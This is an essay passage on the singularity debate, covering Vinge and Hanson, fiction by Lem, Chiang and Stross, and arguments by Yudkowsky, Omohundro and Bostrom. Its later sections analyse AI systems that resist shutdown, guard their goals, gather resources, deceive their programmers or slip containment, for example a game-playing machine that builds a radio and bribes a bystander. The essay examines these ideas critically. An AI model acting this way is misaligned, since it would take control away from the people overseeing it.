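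Hanson's examples show that a runaway is not automatic, but they are weaker evidence about a machine that can redesign its whole mind, which no student or factory worker can do. Hanson also did not believe that growth would stay slow. Sandberg's *Models of Technological Singularity* (2013), a survey of the mathematical models, describes a 1998 model by Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as today and doubles in months, while wages fall along with the price of computers. In other work that year, Hanson fitted world output over two million years to three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. If a fourth period sped up growth by the same factor as either earlier change, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

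By 7 September, Hanson thought that timing was the main point still in dispute. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard for us to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge argued that faster simulations would speed up progress, as they had when humans began to test ideas in their heads. Hanson answered that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that much faster computers had had little effect on the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to make a difference. Hanson replied that even when computers dominated the economy, present trends would give a doubling time of perhaps two years.

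Vinge considered how he might be wrong by imagining an essayist in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had obviously never been possible. He gave the essayist a law he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, which states that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount, so hardware a billion times better would bring only thirty such steps. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but he suggested a way to tell. If people went on building large systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came to work unpredictably, and engineers found it best to describe them in biological terms, the Singularity was probably coming.

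### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge reduced his position to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In 1995 he had called the future beyond the Singularity "completely unknowable". The new wording only compares future progress with past progress and is consistent with all of Bostrom's predictions.

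Vinge still supported the stronger claim, however, because of an intuition. Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, and Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. Over the previous five or ten years, he had also come to find a "more level-headed view of superhumanity", similar to Hanson's, more and more plausible. On 19 September he told the list that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even, he added with a smiley, between a goldfish and a human.

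Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and we depend on it for abilities such as creativity. As part of the level-headed view, Vinge imagined a superhuman whose unconscious mind was vastly better than ours but whose conscious mind was not. He borrowed Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple agents, and suggested that the top agent, which made the decisions, might be hardly deeper than a person. That agent would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, and the whole being would be more creative and competent than any human.

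Hanson took this as a concession, but it only partly helps his case. People could presumably talk to the top level of such a mind and understand what it said, but it might be unable to explain its best decisions, just as people often cannot explain their hunches. The reasons would lie in the hidden parts, where no human could easily follow them. Sullivan observed that large companies already work in much this way. A chief executive of ordinary intelligence makes decisions that depend on more analysis than any one person could do, and Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He therefore thought the Singularity might already have happened.

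Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to end discussion, a habit Anders Sandberg had likened to appealing to God's will. Vinge did not rebuke anyone, but he said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself. He added that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was gradual. He hoped for a gradual transition because it would be much safer, but he did not expect one. On 16 September he wrote that he thought a very sudden takeoff from networks of many small computing devices was most likely. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage such complex software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", a gradual merging of people and machines into a single global organism.

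This did not satisfy Hanson. According to a message that Yudkowsky quoted, he had wanted Vinge to "flesh out and defend his claims", or failing that, he wanted a consensus that Vinge had not backed them with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too. After Vinge's message of 16 September, Hanson gave up and wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when there were superhumans.

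That is a little unfair, because "qualitatively" is supposed to add something. A July message to the list had distinguished being wrong about the future from being unable to imagine its possibilities at all. People in 1898 could not predict 1998, but a science-fiction writer is in trouble only when there is nothing to project. Vinge's narrower claim can be read as a prediction that superhuman progress would bring more of the second kind of failure. But he gave no test for telling a difference in kind from a large difference in degree, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claim.

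Some years later, Hanson published an article on the economics of the singularity that treated superhuman minds mainly as a new supply of labour. In a comment that Hanson reproduced on his blog, Vinge credited him with "spectacular insights" and said he had mostly avoided the strangeness of the subject, though some had inevitably crept in towards the end.

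## How fiction and its critics have treated minds beyond human understanding

John Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a superhuman character. A forecaster can simply say that superhuman minds will be strange, but a novelist who accepts Campbell's view still needs a story that human readers can follow. Vinge told Strange Horizons that in hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, you can often see where the author has added something to keep the setting intelligible. Either the superhuman minds have not appeared yet, or something constrains them or keeps them offstage.

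Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does not depict the Singularity itself. Its characters spend it in stasis, cut off from the passage of time, and come out to find that everyone else has vanished. They have theories about what happened but no way to determine which is right.

### Lem's machine that lectures

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem writes in the voice of Golem XIV, a computer that the Pentagon builds to plan its wars. It announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and the army hands it over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to invited scholars. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the complete work in 1981.

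In Lem's account, the project aimed at an informational capacity more than 1,900 times a human's. Golem can in principle form thoughts up to 400,000 times faster than a person, so an hour of its thinking would equal about 46 years of ours. But Lem makes little of these numbers, because he thinks the important differences come in discrete steps.

Golem explains the steps by comparing a growing mind to a balloon that rises through layers of cloud. As a brain expands, it becomes more intelligent until it reaches a "zone of silence", where its abilities fail and it can regain them, at a higher level, only by being fundamentally rebuilt. Humans are below the first of these zones and Golem is just above it. Another machine, Honest Annie, has passed one more and no longer answers questions. Golem got through by dividing itself in two so that one part could rebuild the other. Its predecessor, Golem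 XIII, went higher and got stuck, and its makers scrapped it as schizophrenic.

In Lem's scheme, no mind can tell in advance whether it will get through the next barrier or be trapped there. Golem does not know how many barriers there are, and it has as much trouble communicating with Honest Annie as people have with Golem. Unpredictability is therefore a relation between neighbouring levels of intelligence, and superhuman minds face it too. Golem supports the scheme with an analogy to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The analogy is loose, since mathematicians can often prove such a truth by moving to a stronger system.

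Golem tells its audience that they can learn without limit, but "only in a human way", so they could add to their knowledge forever and never reach the next level. This contradicts Greg Egan's view that patience and a large notebook would be enough for comprehension. Golem's best argument comes from chimpanzees that have learned sign language. A man can present himself to them as a runner, a father or a juggler, but not as a mathematician or a priest. Hanson would answer that people have general language and chimpanzees do not, an objection Golem does not address in the lectures.

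Lem gets around Campbell's difficulty by printing only what Golem has simplified. The fictional editor explains that most of Golem's remarks are unsuitable for general publication, some because nobody alive could understand them, and Golem describes its grand style as a mask it wears for its hosts. In a comment on Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* page, Lem said that many of the machine's views on the accidental creation of man were his own, "only expressed with more emphasis and pathos", though he did not share its opinion that human emotions are redundant. The lectures show that Lem was very clever, but readers have to take the rest of Golem's superiority on trust.

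In the book, Golem can model the person it is talking to and foresee what that person will think and say, but its hosts cannot tell whether it will answer a question or end the session. They can still measure its electricity use. On the night it falls silent for good, the meter shows that it drew 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes and then nothing. Investigators find damage that most of them consider deliberate, but nobody learns whether Golem and Honest Annie have gone somewhere or died in the attempt. Golem had described this kind of knowledge by comparing people and itself to clever bacteria in a philosopher's blood, which would know nothing of his thoughts but would eventually learn from the decay of his body that he was mortal.

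In *Rozum wyzwolony* ("Reason Liberated"), Karolina Owczarek reads Golem as an example of the technological singularity. The machine fits Vinge's sense of the term, but its effect on society does not. Eighteen years after Golem's departure, its former colleagues are still publishing books about it.

### Vinge's Powers

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge divided the galaxy into regions that permit different levels of thought. Intelligence hardly works at all in the Unthinking Depths around the centre. Earth is in the next region, the Slow Zone, where, as *A Finite Future* (2011) explains, neither real artificial intelligence nor faster-than-light travel is physically possible. Both become possible in the Beyond, where machines can match a human mind. Superhuman minds exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Vinge told Gizmodo that this arrangement makes the Singularity a matter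 of space instead of time. A spaceship can approach it, and people who stay where they are can go on having adventures.

The novel gives no figure for the size of its superhuman minds, which the characters call Powers. In the opening chapter, a Power only days old is already "greater than anything humans could imagine". In a passage quoted by *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews*, a character compares everyone below the Transcend to creatures living in an ocean abyss. Those below mostly experience Powers through the effects of their actions, as when a Power destroys a civilisation or uses a human being as its agent. The characters study Powers in a discipline called applied theology, which draws on records of what earlier Powers have done. They can recognise a hostile Power and try to get away from it without knowing what it is thinking.

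In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge put most of his invention into the Tines, dog-like animals that are individually stupid but form a single person when four or more of them think together. Because a pack is about as intelligent as a human, he could show in detail how its mind works, including what happens to the person when a member dies. The novel is good evidence for Hanson's claim that people can imagine very unfamiliar minds, but it doesn't test whether they can imagine much more intelligent ones.

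The Slow Zone also let Vinge write about the future he had sketched in 1993 for the case where the singularity never happens. In the stories he set there, technical progress runs out after a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as an era of failed dreams. The characters of *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) have never left the Slow Zone and don't know they are in it, so they take its limits for the laws of nature.

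### Chiang's interpreters

Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table" (*Nature*, 2000) is an imaginary editorial from a time when no human has submitted original research for 25 years. Chiang later retitled it "The Evolution of Human Science" (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*). The superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. They share findings directly between brains by digital neural transfer, and human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers.

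Human scientists have therefore turned to hermeneutics, or interpretation. Some decipher the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them, or observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert whose neutrinos nobody can explain. The work is making progress, and experiments have recently confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old metahuman papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility.

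Chiang doesn't say how intelligent the metahumans are, but he does say that people understand some of their research, about a decade late. Sullivan had expected a similar delay. Chiang leaves open whether people fail to follow the research because it is too hard for them or because they cannot receive it in the form in which metahumans think it, and the editorial's facts fit both explanations. Better translators would help if the form is the obstacle, but if the difficulty is, they might only produce more fluent text that people still can't understand.

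4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a physics blog post, argues that Chiang's picture of science is close to existing practice. Most scientists do spend much of their time working out what somebody else has done, but they can usually write to that person and ask, whereas Chiang's metahumans have little reason to reply.

### Stross's people left behind

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the singularity and, like Moravec, measures computing power in instructions per second. The narrator places the singularity soon after the solar system's computing power reaches a million instructions per second for every gram of its planets. The planets have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so the total is 2 × 10³⁶ instructions per second, or 2 × 10²² human brains on Moravec's 1998 estimate. A population of ten billion would have two trillion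 brains' worth of computing each.

Later in the book, superhuman minds that people call the Vile Offspring take the inner planets apart to build more computers. The remaining humans settle around Saturn and eventually have to leave there too. They can see what happened to the planets, but they don't know what all the computing is for. The new minds trade with one another under a system called Economics 2.0, and people who want to take part must change so much that little of them is left. Stross does give the family one superhuman mind they can talk to, a robot cat. It talks like a bored, sarcastic human because it finds this useful, and it turns out to have been manipulating the family for decades. Lem's Golem used its baroque style for the same purpose.

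All these authors had to decide what the superhuman minds want, because a story with human characters needs survivors. Golem has no interest in power. Chiang's metahumans have so much that they have no reason to compete with anyone. A critic in Strange Horizons noted that the Powers only occasionally turn their attention back to the rest of the galaxy. Even the Vile Offspring give people time to leave. None of this follows from the minds' intelligence, so fiction is a poor guide to how likely people are to survive, however carefully an author has thought about the minds.

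### The singularity as religion in secular dress

The applied theologians in Vinge's novel are partly a joke, but some of his commentators seriously compared the Singularity to religion. In the 1998 exchange, the novelist David Brin placed it in a long tradition of hoping that people might rise to a higher state, which for most of history they had sought through prayer, moral conduct or mental discipline. Brin thought that the past century had added "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching that state through knowledge and skill. He counted Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics and the promise of nuclear electricity too cheap to meter among its earlier forms, and said that it often came with contempt for ordinary society.

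Brin nevertheless believed that a singularity was highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept." Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he thought only a rapid growth in wisdom could save us from them. This is a reason to hope for a singularity but not evidence that one is coming, so Brin's argument shows the same habit he had just described.

Anders Sandberg located the religious element more exactly by separating three things that people meant by "singularity". Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, reported them in the same exchange:

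- the Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by moving their minds into computers;
- the Inflexion Point, at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down;
- the Wall, or Prediction Horizon, a date beyond which we can't foresee or understand much of what happens.

The Inflexion Point is not mysterious. The Wall describes the forecaster's ignorance and would move if the forecaster learned more. Vinge said the Wall was part of what he had meant. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it is so overwhelming. He warned that discussions of it tend to close with the remark that "we cannot predict anything", which ends inquiry as "the Will of God" does for some believers. He added that people who see the Transcension as destiny come to feel helpless.

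In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison of popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and other enthusiasts with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found that both groups of writers feel alienated from the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to living there in purified bodies. The roboticists expect the new body to be a machine or a simulation that frees the mind from death. Geraci also spent time with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and with users of the virtual world Second Life. He argued that such promises bring prestige and money to the research.

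Geraci's account fits Kurzweil much better than it fits Vinge. "Apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "unveiling", and apocalyptic books describe the coming world at length, as Kurzweil does with dates and quantities. The claim that nobody can know anything about that world is closer to a different religious tradition, which holds that we can say only what God is not. If both the detailed forecast and the refusal to forecast count as religious, we can't use that label to decide which to believe.

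The usual reply goes further and denies that the resemblance bears on whether the forecast is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single dense state, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers settled the matter with measurements, above all of the faint microwave radiation left over from that state. Likewise, whether machines will surpass people depends on hardware, software and how hard intelligence is to improve, not on whether anyone finds the prospect comforting.

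The reply is correct about the arguments, but much of what the public hears about the singularity is testimony. If people would find a belief attractive whether or not it was true, the number and enthusiasm of its believers are weak evidence for it. Vinge suspected that he himself had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would satisfy some inner need. He noticed that Yudkowsky's comments moved him because they presented the singularity as both good and inevitable. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had made this pair of claims regardless of their truth, but added that sometimes the claims are true.

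The religious reading is more useful for explaining why the unknowability claim appealed to people when a weaker claim would have been enough. People can attach any hope to a future that nobody can describe, and critics can't find mistakes in its details. Such a future also inspires awe in its believers, which a forecast of faster economic growth does not. Yudkowsky chose his life's work when he read Vinge, and he was responding to more than a technical prediction.

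Writers may so often treat size and unpredictability as inseparable because they picture a superintelligence as something like the God of the Bible, who is both all-powerful and beyond human understanding. Someone who starts from that picture and accepts that a superintelligence would be immensely powerful will take for granted that it would also be incomprehensible. But Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, found religious language where no one was describing a superhuman intelligence or promising a paradise. In *"Blessed by the Algorithm"* (2020), she examined tweets by people who used that phrase when a social media feed or a gig-work app had brought them good luck. These programs were far less intelligent than their users, who could not see how the programs worked but had to live with the results.

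## Predicting results without predicting actions, 2007 to 2020

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people who had heard of the singularity third-hand dismissed it as "geek religion" without having encountered any of the arguments. In a blog post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work, he sorted those arguments into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. LessWrong uses the same classification.

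| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: Kurzweil | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon: Vinge | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far weirder than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable |
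| Intelligence explosion: Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the ascent reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. Kurzweil, for example, forecast the year 2099 by extending the present trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman minds. If Vinge's strong claim is true, nobody can make such a forecast, and if Yudkowsky's is true, the forecast is too slow, because research would speed up once it ran on transistors instead of neurons. The intelligence explosion also conflicts with the event horizon, because it is a prediction that superhuman minds will keep improving themselves.

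The strong explosion claim depends on each improvement continuing to lead, on average, to more than one other. If each leads to 0.9 others of the same size, a single improvement results in ten in total, including itself, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains 117. In these terms, Hanson had argued in 1998 that the average would fall as engineers used up the easy improvements.

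In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted to convince people that superhuman minds were utterly incomprehensible, a view close to Vinge's. In 2007 he still thought that anyone who could foresee all of Deep Blue's moves would play as well as Deep Blue, but he no longer thought that this made the future unpredictable.

### Unpredictable moves and a predictable winner

In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a post from October 2008, Yudkowsky described a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". He and Nate Soares still used the distinction in their 2025 book.

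Chess ratings can be used to estimate the result of a game, though not its moves. The Elo system gives each player a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score in a single game is 1/(1 + 10⁻ˣ), where *x* is *D*/400. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Points the weaker player can expect from 100 games |
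|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

Every extra 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The calculation doesn't involve any moves, so a person who doesn't know the rules of chess could do it.

However, ratings come from past games, and there is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence. The table illustrates how a result can become more predictable as the gap in ratings widens, but it gives no odds for such a contest. Its predictions also depend on both players trying to win.

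Yudkowsky used a thought experiment to show that this uncertainty about moves differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose a spectator writes down, for every position, how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a machine picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position, the spectator assigns the same probabilities to Kasparov's next move and the machine's, yet expects Kasparov to win and the machine to lose. If the spectator always gives Kasparov's actual choice a probability of one half, the machine has about one chance in a trillion of matching him for forty moves, and a single different move may be a blunder.

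When Kasparov makes a move that the spectator thought unlikely, he has probably seen something good that the spectator missed, whereas the machine has probably just drawn a bad move.

The spectator may be unable to infer the result from beliefs about single moves, but only because they can't work out where those moves lead. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the same limitation with a ball that drops into a complex machine with two exits. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the machine works also knows where the ball will come out. But people and computers may know how the machine works and still be unable to work out which exit the ball will take.

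Some readers of Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, the essay about Kasparov and the drive to the airport, thought he was making too much of the ability to predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. One commented that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity was "really such a genius". Another replied that someone who knows the chances at every bounce can work out where the ball will finish. Knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict the result of his game, because the forecast also depends on knowing that he wants to win.

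A commenter drawing on control theory made a better objection. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Predictable results from unpredictable actions are therefore normal for any system that corrects its course, and don't indicate superior intelligence. This is correct, but the unpredictability can have different causes. Someone who knew the weather and the number of people could predict the heating exactly, while a beginner at chess can see the whole board and still not foresee a grandmaster's move, because the beginner is less capable than the grandmaster.

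### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to state how much a mind has achieved without describing how it did so. It requires a list of possible outcomes and the agent's own ranking of them. Count the outcomes that are at least as good, by that ranking, as the one the agent reached. The optimisation power is then

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good),

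measured in bits. For example, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) works out that an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes has scored log₂(8/2), or 2 bits.

Suppose the drive to the airport passes twenty junctions with two ways to turn at each, and only one sequence of turns reaches the airport. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, so a driver who arrives has exerted 20 bits. If 1,024 of the sequences reached the airport, arriving would take only 10 bits. A passenger who thinks the driver has enough power for the trip predicts that the car will follow one of the successful sequences, but doesn't need to know which.

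This score has several limitations as a unit for how far one mind exceeds another in quality. The number of possible outcomes limits how high it can go. Nobody can score more than 3 bits on a choice among eight, so an easy task doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from a competent person. The formula also ignores effort. A commenter on *Optimization*, Yudkowsky's earlier post on the idea, noted that trying every possibility in turn is usually the best method by this standard. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the score by the resources used, and defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. He did not give a formula for combining scores from different domains, and he accepted that exact calculation is impossible outside small, formal ones.

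A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and attempts to include this have had problems. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) describes a version in which someone could make an agent's score arbitrarily low by adding to the list an outcome that has no chance of happening.

Robin Hanson raised a problem with the ranking in a comment on *Optimization*. Unless there are limits on what an agent might prefer, people can explain any behaviour as the successful pursuit of something. For example, any sequence of thirty coin tosses is a 30-bit achievement for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answered that a description of a mind's goals and abilities has to save more words than it uses. Stating the coin's supposed goal requires writing out all thirty results, which is no shorter than reporting them. The short sentence "Kasparov wants to win" helps to predict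 the end of every game he plays. Hanson found it interesting that the problem seldom arises in practice.

Another commenter, Roko, argued that a singularity is unlike chess or building a car because the concepts needed to describe the result don't exist yet. A car designer can list every important property of the finished car, but people today may lack the words for what matters after a singularity. Yudkowsky replied that a modern engineer who lights a house with electricity generated from hot rock miles underground achieves the same result as a candle maker of the past, who knew nothing about that source of energy. This is a good reply when both can recognise the goal, as they can with light. If a superhuman mind cared about something we have no concept of, we could not state the result in advance, however sure we were that it would succeed.

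### Strategies that nobody has thought of

A person who trusts the airport driver knows roughly what a driver can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, published on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety, Yudkowsky (2015) named cases where people lack this knowledge. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do.

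The term always applies to a particular domain and observer. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine every move it might play, but it is containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't knock the board over. Even a superintelligence is containable in noughts and crosses. The nine squares can fill up in at most 362,880 orders, few enough for a computer to check, and anyone who knows the basic strategy can force a draw.

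The real world has no such list of permitted moves. Yudkowsky imagined a machine playing noughts and crosses that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a real case similar to the radio. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to make an oscillator. The algorithm used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts its designers thought relevant.

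The algorithm was far less intelligent than Bird and Layzell, so a system doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them in this way. It may only have to search differently, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and work in a setting with more possibilities than people have considered. A surprising result is therefore weak evidence that the system that produced it is more capable than we are.

Yudkowsky reserved "strong" uncontainability for an agent that uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if we saw it in advance. People in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work.

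The example concerns knowledge more than intelligence. Eleventh-century people had the same kind of brain as we do, and they could presumably have learned the physics, or felt the cold air once the machine was running. The example gives no reason to think that we couldn't understand a superhuman mind's plans after an explanation. But for a person who has to approve a plan before it is carried out, it makes little difference whether they lack the knowledge or the ability to understand it.

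Yampolskiy reproduces arguments from Arbital for and against the view that strong uncontainability would be common. One argument is that human psychology is complicated and poorly mapped, and past discoveries about how to manipulate people often came as a surprise, so a superintelligence may well find more. The opposing argument is that people understand the rules of chemistry and the physics behind them well enough to be confident that no mind, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. How much a superintelligence could surprise us in a subject therefore depends on how much we already know about it.

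### Means that suit many ends

All the forecasts of results so far require some knowledge of what the agent wants, but that knowledge is not always necessary. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* describes somebody who finds alien machinery in space with cables that carry enormous currents without losing energy. The finder could tell that the cables were excellent for moving electricity, and so that something had designed them well, without knowing what the electricity was for.

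In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied similar reasoning to what AI systems will do. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid being harmed, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

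In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off if being turned off means that it plays no chess, even if nobody has given it a fear of death. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, extends the reasoning to other precautions. The robot would harden its body, keep copies of its data in different places, and guard against intruders and deception. It would protect its goals most carefully, because if somebody altered it to play draughts as well, it would spend less time on chess.

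In 2012 Bostrom gave the name "instrumental convergence thesis" to the general version of this idea, that some intermediate steps serve a wide range of final goals. In his 2014 book, he argued that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π has a reason to acquire unlimited resources. The thesis requires less information than Bostrom's 1998 forecast, which required a list of the values that the first superintelligence might have, but it also predicts less. John Danaher, a philosopher who explained the thesis for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, concluded that it makes a superintelligence "slightly more predictable". An observer might expect the chess robot to resist being turned off without knowing how it would do so.

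LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. The "if" in Omohundro's sentence is also important, because a robot that wanted good chess to exist, whoever played it, might welcome being turned off to make room for a better player.

How far the thesis can go is partly a matter of logic. If one option lets an agent reach every outcome that another does, and some more besides, it is at least as good whatever the agent wants. But if the choice is between a fortune and a seat in government, and each opens up things the other doesn't, which is better depends on the agent's goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal study, similarly finds some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but warns that the claim may predict little, because without knowing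 an agent's goals one can't always say which of its options gives it more power. The claim is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly total power, the case that worries Bostrom.

### The assumption of a steady goal

The main objection is that an AI system may not be the kind of thing that pursues a goal by any available means. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of possibilities its designers defined for it. A chess program searches through chess positions, and more computing power lets it search through more of them. But being unplugged is not a chess position, so the program cannot fear it or plan against it.

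The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's choice of a chess robot makes it easy to miss. But a robot that moves around a building, or a system that plans over everything it knows about the world, can consider its own shutdown. Bird and Layzell's algorithm also shows that designers can misjudge which possibilities a system is searching. It searched through physical circuits in a room full of computers, when they thought it was searching through oscillators. The algorithm wasn't an agent with long-term plans, so the example answers only part of the objection.

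A deeper version of the objection is that even a system that can consider the wider world may not have one consistent goal, since people often don't. Omohundro replies that a system able to improve itself will want to make its goals clear and consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a pound for each swap to something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A. It now has what it started with but is three pounds poorer, which gives it a reason to change its preferences if it notices.

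The reply establishes less than Omohundro needs. As Hanson's comment about preferences implies, a system can be consistent while doing almost anything. A robot that twitches all day consistently achieves the goal of twitching, and it has no use for money, allies or spare copies of itself. The drives follow only if the system also has goals for how the world turns out over a fairly long period and can plan to affect it. It is reasonable to expect this of at least some systems, because people want machines that can get difficult things done. But this is a prediction about what engineers will build, and different designs could make it false.

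Instrumental convergence is therefore best read as a conditional forecast that a capable system is likely to seek the usual means if it steadily pursues some result in the world. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for designers preventing it. Soares and Fallenstein don't expect this to be easy, because an agent that merely loses points for deceiving its programmers has a reason to find deceptions that their definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather have an agent that reasons as if it might contain dangerous flaws and so accepts correction.

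An AI that designs a smarter successor, or rewrites itself, also has to predict a mind smarter than its own. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about such a successor "Vingean reflection". The designer can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. It must rely on a general argument instead, and an obvious one is that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A designer that trusts only what it can prove in such a system therefore can't certify a successor that uses the same system, although it may be able to certify one that uses a weaker system. By 2014 researchers had partial solutions for simplified cases, and had found that much of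 the difficulty remained when they replaced proof with probabilities.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In 2019 Yampolskiy turned the event-horizon school's argument about exact actions into a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
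4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof's weak step is the inference that someone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence must be as smart as it is. A person might have a second copy of the superintelligence's program and know every input the original will receive. If the program involves no chance, or the copy uses the same random numbers, the person can run the copy first and see what the original will do. The person's predictions will always be right, but the person will be no smarter than before. A defender of the proof could reply that the real predictor is the person together with the copy, and that the pair is as smart as the superintelligence. This reply rescues the proof by limiting it to what people can work out with their own minds.

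In practice, the copy would often be of little help. The original's inputs include the world's responses to its actions, which nobody has in advance. If the copy runs no faster than the original, its answer arrives too late unless somebody pauses the original. Running the copy to find out whether the program is dangerous also means running a program that may be dangerous.

The proof also doesn't rule out predictions in easy domains. When only one square wins a game of noughts and crosses, a child can predict that a superintelligence trying to win will take it, but that doesn't make the child as intelligent as the superintelligence. The proof shows only that a person can't predict the superintelligence in every domain, including those where people don't know the best action. Yampolskiy allows for this by denying only that anyone can predict "precisely and consistently", so a person may still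 predict many particular actions correctly.

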